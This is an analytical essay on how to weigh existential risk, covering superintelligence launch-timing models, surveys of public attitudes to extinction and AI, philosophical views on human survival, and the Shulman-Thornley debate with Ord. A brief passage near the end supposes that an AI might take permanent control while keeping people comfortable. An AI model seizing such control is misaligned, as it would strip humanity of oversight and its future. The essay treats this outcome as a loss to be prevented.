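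People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom therefore argues that the best date would be earlier if extra weight were given to the interests of the worst off, as many policy analysts do. He doesn't calculate how much earlier.

One view of ageing holds that people have had a full life by about seventy and gain little from further years. This would favour a later launch, because the old would gain less from superintelligence while the young could lose the normal lifespan they expect. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because they now come with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

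### Economic growth as the prize

Before his work on safety budgets, Jones studied a similar choice in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), with economic growth as the main benefit. In the 2023 working-paper version, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction for each year it runs. Under these assumptions, society should keep running it until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10% divided by 1%), compared with about six times in the United States today.

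In Jones's later model, how long society should run the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which the parameter θ measures. If θ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich they are. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. If θ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start running the AI, for either value of θ.

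Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk worth taking for a permanent rise in growth from 2% to 10%. He then supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, and finally that it makes consumption infinite.

| θ | Growth of 10% | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
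| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When θ is 2 or more, consumption can't raise well-being above a certain level, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. This limit doesn't apply to the benefits of a longer life. For someone thinking only of their own survival, a lower chance of dying of cancer offsets a higher chance of dying in an AI catastrophe.

The cut-offs of 25% to 30% in the lower rows come almost entirely from the fall in the death rate. With Jones's effective discount rate of 1%, the discounted formula above gives 1 − (0.5% + 1%) ÷ (1% + 1%), or 25%, without any gain in consumption. His planner also counts people born later, but existing people who discounted their own future at 1% would reach the same cut-offs.

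The economist's constant death rate of 1% a year is close to the share of people who actually die each year, but it implies that people alive today have another hundred years to live on average. Bostrom's 2.5% implies a realistic remaining lifespan but too many deaths each year. A model with a realistic mix of ages would avoid both errors.

In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extends Jones's first model by letting the economy grow at 2% a year without AI. This weakens the case for taking risks, because people still get richer if they decline the gamble. In a case close to the 40-year example, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

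Houlden then tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only if extra consumption loses its value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. At best, it raises the discounted value of the future by about 3%, and typical losses are around 0.4%. When Houlden let the planner choose the length of the pause, the original results favoured pausing in only a few cases, but a correction in August 2025 showed that the code had missed some others.

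### What the critics dispute

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this whole approach in *Full speed ahead!* He guesses, without citing a survey, that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Independently of that guess, he argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

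Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that a heart patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but an analysis of the risks can still inform it. This defends using the calculation as advice, but it doesn't settle who may act on it. A patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, while a developer who launches superintelligence also risks the lives of people who would have refused.

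Several commenters pointed out that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, living people want their children to grow up, and many want the world to continue after them. Bostrom agrees that grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but notes that young people may prefer an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He expects these concerns to roughly cancel out. No similar concern offsets the wish for humanity to survive, which he leaves for a separate analysis. The 11-year delay in the commenter's calculation suggests that even a modest concern of this kind could outweigh most of his refinements.

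Another commenter pointed to a footnote that allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity killed. In the simplest model, killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years is then about as good as doing nothing. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when average life expectancy rises, and was not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing a technology to develop. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that a higher life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

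A more practical weakness is how Bostrom treats life extension by other means. He accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough without superintelligence could postpone the best launch date considerably, even if the breakthrough were still only expected. If ageing were about to slow by 90%, fewer people would die during a fifty-year delay than in ten years at today's death rates. He models a large fall in death rates but, as a commenter complained, never estimates how likely one is. That probability matters a good deal. If there were a one-in-five chance that ordinary medicine would give existing people the same 1,400 years, their life expectancy without superintelligence would be 312 years, and the cut-off would fall from 97% to 78%. With an even chance, it would fall to 49%.

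Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He would welcome progress in cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. But he noted that hardly anyone signs up for it, though current methods may already preserve people well enough. He thinks that if people were safe from both ordinary death and the collapse of civilization, their interests would favour developing AI much more slowly.

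He also says that he does not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but regards it as one part of a more plausible view, like a caucus in a parliament. One commenter found this hard to reconcile with the paper, which calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only on one view. Häggström calls the passage limiting the paper to existing people a "deniability clause", and fears that policymakers will take the numbers as a recommendation.

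### Why delay and spending are different questions

These models are mostly about when to launch AI, with the pace of safety research set by assumption. Spending on that research could speed it up. In Bostrom's basic model with a 20% initial risk, choosing the best launch date adds less than a year to expected lifespan compared with launching at once. If research removed half of the risk each year instead of a tenth, expected lifespan would rise by about 150 years.

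The prospect of a very long life strengthens the case for spending on safety. A one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction is worth 0.4 years to someone who expects to live another 40, and 14 years to someone who expects to live another 1,400 if superintelligence is launched successfully. Even if future years are discounted at 3%, the cut is worth nearly twice as much to the second person. Someone who wants superintelligence soon because it might cure ageing therefore also has good reason to want a larger safety budget.

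These models apply directly to safety measures, such as long testing before a release, that postpone any medical benefits an AI system would bring. They apply much less to research that can proceed alongside development, which is what the AI money in Shulman and Thornley's package would mainly fund. Houlden doubts that a pause alone would make AI safer, and thinks it should come with investment in safety.

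The argument for haste does not apply to nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Taking missiles off hair-trigger alert or stockpiling respirators does not delay any cure. Limits on dangerous laboratory research might delay some medicines, but most of the money in Shulman and Thornley's package is for detecting and preparing for outbreaks. The benefits of superintelligence therefore give people alive today almost no reason to reject the package.

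Bostrom points out that a large nuclear war or a bad engineered pandemic would be devastating for existing people even if humanity later recovered, and he counts this danger among the drawbacks of waiting for superintelligence. But governments can also spend money to reduce the danger directly. Anyone who expects superintelligence to add centuries to their life has more reason to want this spending, because they would lose more by dying in a war or a pandemic before it arrives.

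## What ordinary people value about human survival

Many people want humanity to carry on after they die, but the calculations so far mostly treat people as if they cared only about how long and how well they live. If that wish is common and strong, a budget that serves people alive today should perhaps reflect it, even without giving any weight to the welfare of anyone born later.

### Whether the last deaths are the worst

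Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Their main question adapts Parfit's comparison of catastrophes. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most put them in that order. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and 100% dead.

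With 8 billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills the remaining 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only deaths will judge the first step four times as bad, while someone who cares most about humanity's lost future will judge the second worse. The table shows the share of people who chose the second step as worse, and so found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
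|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Description of a very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |

In the plain version, most members of the public judged the catastrophes mainly by how many living people they would kill, which fits the argument from living people. Schubert and colleagues think sympathy for the victims distracts people from the future, which would explain why more people found extinction uniquely bad when the question was about zebras rather than humans.

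The rise from 23% to 50% is harder to interpret. Participants were reminded to consider the long-term consequences and told that extinction would leave humanity no future, so some may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted and given it. The 77% figure is for a future without war, crime or depression, which few people expect. In a separate study of 183 Americans, the average participant thought the future would be about as good as the present.

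Participants in that study also said whether they thought the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, as the total view implies. Their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint of 4. Yet 78% of them thought human extinction would be bad. Many people evidently want humanity to survive even though they aren't convinced that extra happy lives make the world better.

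### How likely, and how important

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 people. Three were surveys, two in the United States (185 and 251 people) and one in China (143 people). The other two, with 1,000 and 568 Americans, were experiments in which the researchers tried to change how much people prioritized preventing extinction.

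About two-thirds of the people in each survey said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, and most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad. American participants also rated possible reasons why it would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Only the last is about harm to people alive at the time.

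The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%, though the samples were small enough that this difference could be due to chance. Participants thought extinction would have to be much more likely before it became society's highest priority, with median answers of 30% in the United States and 40% in China.

A threshold of 30% doesn't directly conflict with the cost-benefit calculations, even though in those calculations cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point can justify hundreds of billions of dollars. A government should spend where money achieves most, and respondents weren't told what more spending would achieve. More than nine in ten Americans in the first survey thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but someone who believes that could still expect the next billion dollars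 to do more good in hospitals.

People's priorities also depended heavily on the question. When it mentioned no other issue, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. It came ahead of transport and car crashes, and car crashes are one of the risks governments use to set a price on safety. Participants disagreed more about extinction's rank than about any other issue's.

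In the first experiment, some participants began by saying how likely a disaster would have to be to become the top priority if it would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered their median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, presumably because they noticed how much more was at stake, but had no detectable effect on how they would divide resources between extinction and other issues. In the second, one group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. Their priorities didn't change either, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group.

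The untreated groups in the two experiments give some reason to doubt Coleman and colleagues' suggestion that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. On nearly the same scale, from −3 for other issues to +3 for extinction, one group averaged +0.54 and the other, two months later, averaged −0.68. That gap is far larger than any effect of the experimental treatments. The two groups may have included different kinds of people, or earlier questions may have affected their answers, but a government could not infer a stable preference from either average.

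### What a typed percentage means

A smaller survey, reported in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, suggests similar caution about the probabilities. In July 2018, 395 Americans gave median estimates for the chance of extinction of 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. The 50-year estimate matters most for people now living, and at a constant rate it comes to only 0.2% per decade. The mean for the same period was higher, at 8%, or about 1.7% per decade, because a minority gave very high numbers.

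Participants typed their own percentages, and few typed anything between 0% and 1%. A third gave exactly 0% for the next 50 years. Earlier surveys by Spencer Greenberg offered a list of options, six of them below 1%, and the medians ranged from 1% down to 0.00001%, even with identical wording. As a commenter on the 2018 survey pointed out, someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may type "1%" because it feels like the bottom of the scale. In a cost-benefit analysis, that answer would count ten thousand times as much as one in a million.

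The same participants rated, from 0 to 10, how much the government prioritises preventing extinction (median 2.5) and how much it should (median 6.2). Their estimates of the risk correlated only weakly (about 0.19) with how much priority they wanted. Another commenter suspected that people would give similar answers about education or healthcare, because they want more of most things when they don't have to choose between them. Forty-nine participants volunteered that they rarely or never think about extinction.

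### Surveys that ask for money

Surveys that ask how much society should spend come closer to measuring willingness to pay. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans what share of global income goes to reducing extinction risk and what share should. The median answers were 2% and 11%. The second figure is not far below Jones's 15.8%. In the United States, 11% of income would be more than $3 trillion a year, about eighty times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's package.

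The resemblance to Jones's result is probably a coincidence, because respondents weren't told how far the risk would fall or what people would have to give up. For an American with an average share of output, 11% is about $9,900 a year. A 5% risk over a century is about 0.05% a year, so removing all of it for that amount would cost about $20 million per expected death prevented, somewhat above the government's current VSL. Removing only a tenth of it for the same amount would cost $200 million per expected death prevented, far more than people pay for safety anywhere else.

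People are also bad at estimating small shares of large budgets. In a 2010 WorldPublicOpinion poll, the median American thought foreign aid took 25% of the federal budget and that 10% would be about right. The true figure was around 1%. Someone who says that 11% of income should go to preventing extinction may mean only "several times as much as now". Asking for dollar amounts instead wouldn't necessarily help. *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) reports, from four studies, that trouble grasping large numbers hampers the public's understanding of government spending.

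Experimenters can avoid hypothetical answers by using real money. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", which wiped out their accumulated bonus and stopped them from earning more. They could invest to lower this risk but did so poorly, which shows that people handle such risks badly even when they have a stake in them. But the experiment doesn't measure how much they value humanity, because they stood to lose only a bonus.

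A more realistic survey covers asteroid monitoring, which the government already does. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60% of Americans said monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, more than for any other goal listed. Sending astronauts to the Moon and Mars came last. NASA's planetary defence office received about $150 million a year as of 2022, or 45 cents per American. The survey is good evidence that people prefer asteroid monitoring to Moon landings, but it doesn't show how much they would pay for it.

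Stated preferences can therefore show that most people think extinction would be bad, expect governments to act, and want more done than they believe is being done now. They can also show people's reasons. They can't yet provide a price for the formula, because people's answers barely change with the quantities that should determine that price.

### Concern about AI

Recent polls on AI show that people's concern about a risk can differ greatly from the priority they give it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports another September poll, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

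Fewer people believe that a disaster is likely than are concerned about one. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, of whom 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. The headline overstates the finding, since a voter can care about a danger and still rank the cost of living above it. But a quarter of voters apparently expect extinction and don't treat it as a leading political issue, which is hard to explain if they are simply concerned for their own lives.

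Even fewer people name AI unprompted. In *British public perception of existential risks* (2024), Elsey and Moss asked roughly 1,450 British adults to name the three most likely causes of extinction in the next hundred years. They estimate that 58% of the public would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. In an earlier British poll that offered AI as an option, 17% chose it. Americans choosing from a list in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put nuclear war first, at 55%. The public's ranking differs sharply from Ord's, which puts AI first.

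Politics now also affects the answers. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Nanda and Alexander hoped that the danger to people's own lives would persuade where talk of the far future did not. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 study of messages about AI, offers little support for this hope. In a test with 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. This is evidence about what moves people to act, and it doesn't show that the message about existential risk is false.

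The public is more decided on policy. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In many cases, Bostrom's calculation favours a quick launch because it might bring centuries of life. The poll suggests that most people's first instinct is more cautious, though the pollsters didn't ask them to weigh caution against the chance of a much longer life.

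### Scheffler's doomsday

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people have a large stake in humanity's future even if its end would not shorten their own lives. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks his audience to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In a second scenario, everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but the people now alive are the last. He uses "afterlife" to mean the continued life of other people, which Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* compares to what John Stuart Mill called "the onward rush of mankind".

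Scheffler expects most people to react with dismay and to lose interest in much of what they do. Some projects would plainly lose their point, such as the search for a cure for cancer, whose success may lie far in the future (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout). Scheffler thinks other things might also matter less, and Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists music, literature, history and even the pleasures of food and sex among them. He writes that people would become "less emotionally invested" in such things and less convinced of their worth (quoted in Cholbi 2015).

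Scheffler contrasts this with how people respond to their own mortality. *Death and the Afterlife*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, observes that many people who have given up hope of living forever still care about their work and relationships. He concludes that, in one respect, the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to people than their own survival.

If he is right, calculations based on the VSL leave out a loss to the living. In the infertility scenario, everyone alive would lose something they depend on, but the harm measured by the VSL would be zero because nobody's risk of death rises. This loss would also make extinction worse for the living than a catastrophe that spared a few million people, who could carry on what others had begun.

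The evidence for Scheffler's prediction is mixed. In the sterility version of Schubert and colleagues' question, which comes closest to his second scenario, 47% of British participants and only 29% of Americans thought the step from 80% to 100%, which ends humanity, was the worse one. But participants were comparing two losses, and those who chose the first may still have thought the second would ruin their lives. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* found that a third of Americans believe the world will end in their lifetime, yet there is no sign that a third of Americans have stopped finding their work worthwhile. Religious people who expect the world to end may also expect something better to follow, so they aren't quite in Scheffler's scenario.

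Another difficulty is that humanity will end some day whatever anyone does. If a child's life has value only because later generations will follow, the lives of the last generation have none, and neither, it seems, do the lives of anyone before them. Scheffler discusses the boy in *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding, and agrees that most people find this funny. People seem to need humanity to last a good while longer, perhaps several generations. Other philosophers accept that the end of humanity would be lamentable but think people could find enough other worthwhile things to do. Hiller, a philosopher who compares how people value present and future generations, argues that philosophers would benefit from working with social scientists. Scheffler's prediction would be an obvious one for them to test.

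### The value of humanity, and debts to the past

Johann Frick's 2017 article *On the Survival of Humanity* gives a reason to preserve humanity that doesn't depend on anyone's projects. Frick thinks humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the fitting response to something of final value is to help preserve it. People already think this way about languages and animal species. Someone can want to save the tiger without believing that each additional tiger improves the world. Frick can therefore hold that humanity should continue while denying that there is a general reason to create more happy people.

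This view fits well with a finding by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*. They found that people prefer a longer future with fewer people alive at once, such as one million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one with more people alive at once. The long future in this example contains 300 billion person-years of life, the same amount that today's population would live in less than forty years. If people cared only about the total amount of good life, they would have no reason to prefer spreading it over a longer time.

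Frick's argument doesn't imply any particular level of government spending. It also gives little extra reason to prevent a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people but leaves humanity able to recover, since humanity, which he values, would survive. Most of Shulman and Thornley's package is aimed at pandemics of that kind, so the case for it rests mainly on the deaths it would prevent.

In *The Precipice*, Ord gives several reasons for concern about existential risk besides the harm to people now living and the loss of the future. One is that people inherited medicine, laws and languages from some ten thousand generations, and although they can't give anything back to the dead, they can pass the inheritance on. Following Edmund Burke, Ord describes society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. A generation that let humanity die out would fail to pass on what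 its ancestors had sacrificed much to keep going.

Ord suggests judging humanity's character as one would judge a person's, by virtues such as prudence and patience. By that standard, humanity resembles a reckless adolescent whose powers have outgrown its self-control, and taking large risks with everything it has would be a vice even if the gamble paid off. He adds that if there is no other intelligent life, human extinction would leave no one able to understand the universe.

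These reasons appeal to different people. Someone with no interest in cosmic significance may strongly object to wasting what earlier generations built, and the loss of human progress was among the reasons Coleman and colleagues' participants endorsed most strongly. The argument from virtue is the hardest to apply to a budget, because prudence forbids both reckless neglect and spending a fortune on safety measures that don't work.

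### Ordinary values or mild longtermism

These values can reasonably be called ordinary, because people hold them without having read any philosophy and none requires the claim that a future with more happy people is better. They also depend much less on the size of the future than a longtermist's sum of lives does. If humanity could last a billion years instead of ten thousand, the longtermist would have 100,000 times as much at stake. Scheffler's reason for valuing survival would hardly get stronger, because a musician's work doesn't need a billion years of listeners, and a debt to one's ancestors would hardly grow either.

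These reasons can also reasonably be called a mild form of longtermism. A duty to protect future generations concerns people who don't exist yet, and many participants gave the future more weight after a questionnaire reminded them of it. MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, though not necessarily the highest one. Someone who agrees with Frick and thinks the danger is serious could accept that view without adding up future lives. If so, an argument that relies on these reasons is no longer an alternative to longtermism.

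The answer depends on whether a calculation restricted to existing people should count only what happens to them or everything they want. Under the narrower rule, it should include their deaths and, if Scheffler is right, the damage to their projects, but not Frick's value or Ord's debt to the past. Under the broader rule, it should include all of these, along with any wish they have for a flourishing civilization in the year 30,000. Jones's baseline uses the narrower rule, which is better for testing whether self-interest alone can justify large spending, because the broader rule would also count a committed longtermist's concern for trillions of unborn people as an interest of someone alive today.

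## What longtermist premises add

Shulman and Thornley compare two governments. One counts only what happens to people alive today and funds every catastrophe-preventing measure that passes a cost-benefit test on those terms. The other follows a strong longtermist policy, which treats the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. They claim that the first would reduce existential risk "by almost as much" as the second, even though it ignores trillions of possible lives.

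### Why the two governments would buy similar things

Both governments would begin with the same projects. Many longtermists prioritize AI safety research because they attribute much of this century's existential risk to AI. The research also passes a cost-benefit test, since an AI catastrophe could kill the people paying for it. The same is true of safer laboratories and early detection of new pathogens. In Shulman and Thornley's graph of lives saved per dollar against existential risk removed per dollar, many of the best measures do well on both. They call each measure's position provisional, so the graph illustrates their claim but adds no evidence for it.

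Their other reason is that extra spending soon achieves much less, partly because measures overlap. In their example of safer research and an observatory, the first measure cuts a 1% risk from engineered pathogens by 0.5 percentage points and the second cuts it by 0.25. A third that halved the remaining risk would cut it by 0.125. Once a government has funded everything that passes the test, there is less risk left for the remaining, expensive measures to reduce.

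How much more a longtermist government would reduce the risk depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish. Suppose the risk is 1% and each $100 billion spent halves the remaining risk. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth about $5.2 trillion to Americans now living. A government that counted only their interests would stop after spending a little over $500 billion, with the risk down to about 0.03% and 97% of the possible reduction achieved. A longtermist government could remove only the last 0.03 points, however much it spent.

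The result reverses if the first measures reduce risk only slightly. In Jones's model, a self-interested society facing a 1% risk should spend nothing once all ten years of costs are counted, even though spending could eventually halve the risk. Only the longtermist government would then reduce it. The claim of "almost as much" therefore depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody has measured.

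Ord's objections to the package also bear on this claim. In the discussion of the draft that Shulman and Thornley posted in March 2023, he expected ordinary cost-benefit analysis to justify only a more modest package. If he is right, the gap between the two policies is wider. International cost-sharing could narrow it again, but he thought relying on agreements weakened the claim that nobody needs to go beyond cost-benefit analysis.

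To a longtermist, a small difference in risk can also be a large difference in value. If the future would otherwise hold 10 trillion lives, a difference of 0.03 percentage points amounts to 3 billion expected lives.

### Where their budgets differ

Longtermist premises make the clearest difference to the case for what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, which improve humanity's long-term prospects but do little for people alive today. Their main example is a refuge, a large, well-equipped shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilization.

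Suppose a refuge holds 10,000 Americans, and there is a 1% chance that a catastrophe this decade kills everyone outside it. The refuge saves 100 people in expectation, worth $1.4 billion at the current official value of a statistical life. If the survivors have an even chance of rebuilding, the refuge also cuts existential risk by half a percentage point. A longtermist would pay an enormous sum for that reduction, while a government counting only people alive today should pay no more for the refuge than it would to prevent 100 road deaths.

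The two governments would also rank nuclear war differently. On Ord's figures for the next century, nuclear war accounts for more than a quarter of the combined risk of global catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, but less than 1% of the combined existential risk from the three. With a fixed budget, a longtermist government would probably move money from nuclear measures to AI and pandemic measures that fail a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley expect this to change existential risk very little, because the best AI and pandemic measures would already have funding. The amount moved would also be small, since nuclear measures make up at most $10 billion of their roughly $320 billion package.

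Longtermists have two further reasons to care about nuclear war, even if humanity would survive it. The war could leave humanity more vulnerable to other existential dangers, and it could make the societies that shape the future worse.

Third, longtermist premises give value to preventing catastrophes that end humanity's prospects without killing the people alive at the time. For example, AI might take permanent control while leaving most people fed and housed. If half of Ord's 10% estimate of existential risk from AI this century were of this kind, five percentage points would involve no mass death. A calculation based on the VSL gives no value to reducing that part of the risk.

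Present people would still have a stake, because they would have to live under whatever took control. They might be willing to pay a lot to avoid that, and a complete cost-benefit analysis would include that amount. Their interests would justify the least spending if the loss of control came after their deaths, or if life remained pleasant for them while their descendants lost any chance of something better. Research that keeps AI systems under human control would help prevent both deadly and peaceful losses of control, so the distinction affects how much to spend on AI more than what to spend it on.

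### Altruistic willingness to pay

A government can fund refuges without adopting longtermism if its citizens want them. Shulman and Thornley use "altruistic willingness to pay" to mean the amount people would give to uphold their moral commitments, including those to future generations. They follow the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people suffer a loss when others violate their moral commitments, and that cost-benefit analysis should measure this loss by what people would pay to prevent it.

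American officials have already counted the value people place on things they don't expect to use themselves. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. It noted that even a few cents each would be enough for the benefits to exceed the costs. In 1989 an appeals court struck down an official method for measuring environmental damage because it left out the value people place on wilderness they never expect to visit.

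If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for pure longtermist goods, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them (330 million × $5). Shulman and Thornley say this would be enough to build extensive refuges, though they don't say what a refuge would cost. They suspect that the first refuges would provide most of the benefit that refuges can. If so, a modest budget would again come close to what a strong longtermist would want.

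The $5 figure is an illustration. The surveys of public attitudes to extinction don't yet provide a reliable price for humanity's survival. An average can also hide disagreement. If 1% of Americans would pay $500 each and the rest nothing, the average is $5, but an equal tax on everyone would leave 99% of them worse off by their own standards.

Shulman and Thornley answer two objections to counting such payments. The first is that it involves double counting. People who care about others care about their costs as well as their benefits, so including only the benefits makes everyone pay too much. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't have to pay for refuges built today, so they have no costs to subtract. The second objection is that moral causes belong to charities. They reply that some people will contribute only if they know that enough others are contributing too, which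 a government can guarantee.

This gives longtermists the political task of persuading people to care about the distant future. As more citizens come to care, the amount they would pay rises, and so does the justified budget. Shulman and Thornley see environmentalism as grounds for optimism, since it grew from a fringe movement into a major moral cause in about six decades.

### The overshoot argument

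Shulman and Thornley argue against basing policy directly on the longtermist premise mainly because it would justify almost any sacrifice today for a tiny cut in existential risk. They think a government that acted on this premise would have many costly measures to fund. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even very small risks. It could also build self-sustaining underground colonies, whose residents would live permanently apart from the rest of the world and train to rebuild civilization.

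To pay for all this quickly, the government would have to raise taxes and cut programmes that hardly affect existential risk, such as Social Security, many kinds of medical care, parks and sport. Very cautious regulation could also deprive people of new medicines. Most citizens would stop supporting such a government, so Shulman and Thornley call the policy democratically unacceptable.

Ord denied that longtermists are committed to anything like this. Someone can believe people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to the sacrifices a government may demand. Most people who believe foreigners matter as much as their neighbours accept such limits. A longtermist may also be unsure of the theory, object to coercion, or take account of what voters will tolerate.

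Toby Ord pointed to his own advice in *The Precipice*, where he estimated that the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its output on existential risks. He recommended at least a hundredfold increase, enough to exceed what the world spends on ice cream, and suggested 1% of output as a possible longer-term target. That is about seven times the share of American income that Shulman and Thornley's package would take each year, but it is hardly an extreme sacrifice.

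Thornley replied that the overshoot objection was aimed only at the best-known longtermist argument, which adds up the good lives an enormous future could contain. He agreed that other longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but complained that they give a government no way to decide how much risk a measure must remove for each $1 billion it costs. This is a fair criticism of appeals to humanity's debt to its ancestors, and Ord's 1% is a judgement that he doesn't derive from any such rule. But Thornley's own criterion has a similar gap until somebody measures altruistic willingness to pay.

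Ord and Thornley also disagreed about the word "unacceptable". Ord thought "infeasible" would be more accurate, because elected leaders may act on ideals that voters don't yet share, as some did in ending slavery. Thornley said he didn't object to advocacy for future people, but thought it would be wrong, as well as impractical, for a government to go far beyond what its citizens would pay. Ord accepted this for a policy that halved incomes to lower the risk by one in a million, but doubted it for small programmes, such as one that spends $10 million to save a tenth of a life. Thornley agreed that such a programme was not unacceptable, and limited his claim to policies whose total cost far exceeds what people are willing to bear.

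Ord called the comparison with strong longtermism "something of a straw man", since he knew of no serious advocate of ignoring feasibility. Thornley thought the comparison was still worth making for policymakers who know only the argument from enormous numbers of future lives, since they might assume that its supporters want to ignore feasibility. By the end the two largely agreed. Ord wanted campaigners to use longtermist arguments, which he thought could move voters in a way that cost-benefit analysis doesn't. Thornley had no objection as long as the campaigners' proposals passed the test of cost-benefit analysis plus altruistic willingness to pay.

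Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to that limit in private as well as in public, even after governments have funded everything within it. Otherwise, they argue, other citizens may fear that longtermists in office will sacrifice them for the future, and may shut longtermists out of politics altogether. They compare this to Parfit's stranded hitchhiker, whom a driver will rescue only if he believes that the hitchhiker will pay him later. Like the hitchhiker after the rescue, someone who believes that the future matters overwhelmingly has a strong reason to break the promise once in power. This is presumably why Shulman and Thornley also want the criterion written into executive orders and law.

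### How much the future is worth when risk stays high

Both sides of that exchange assume that counting future people greatly raises the value of surviving this century. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that this is doubtful for anyone who thinks that the risk is high and will stay high. It grants that future lives count fully and uses a simple model, due to Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

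v × (1 − r) ÷ r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of life. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

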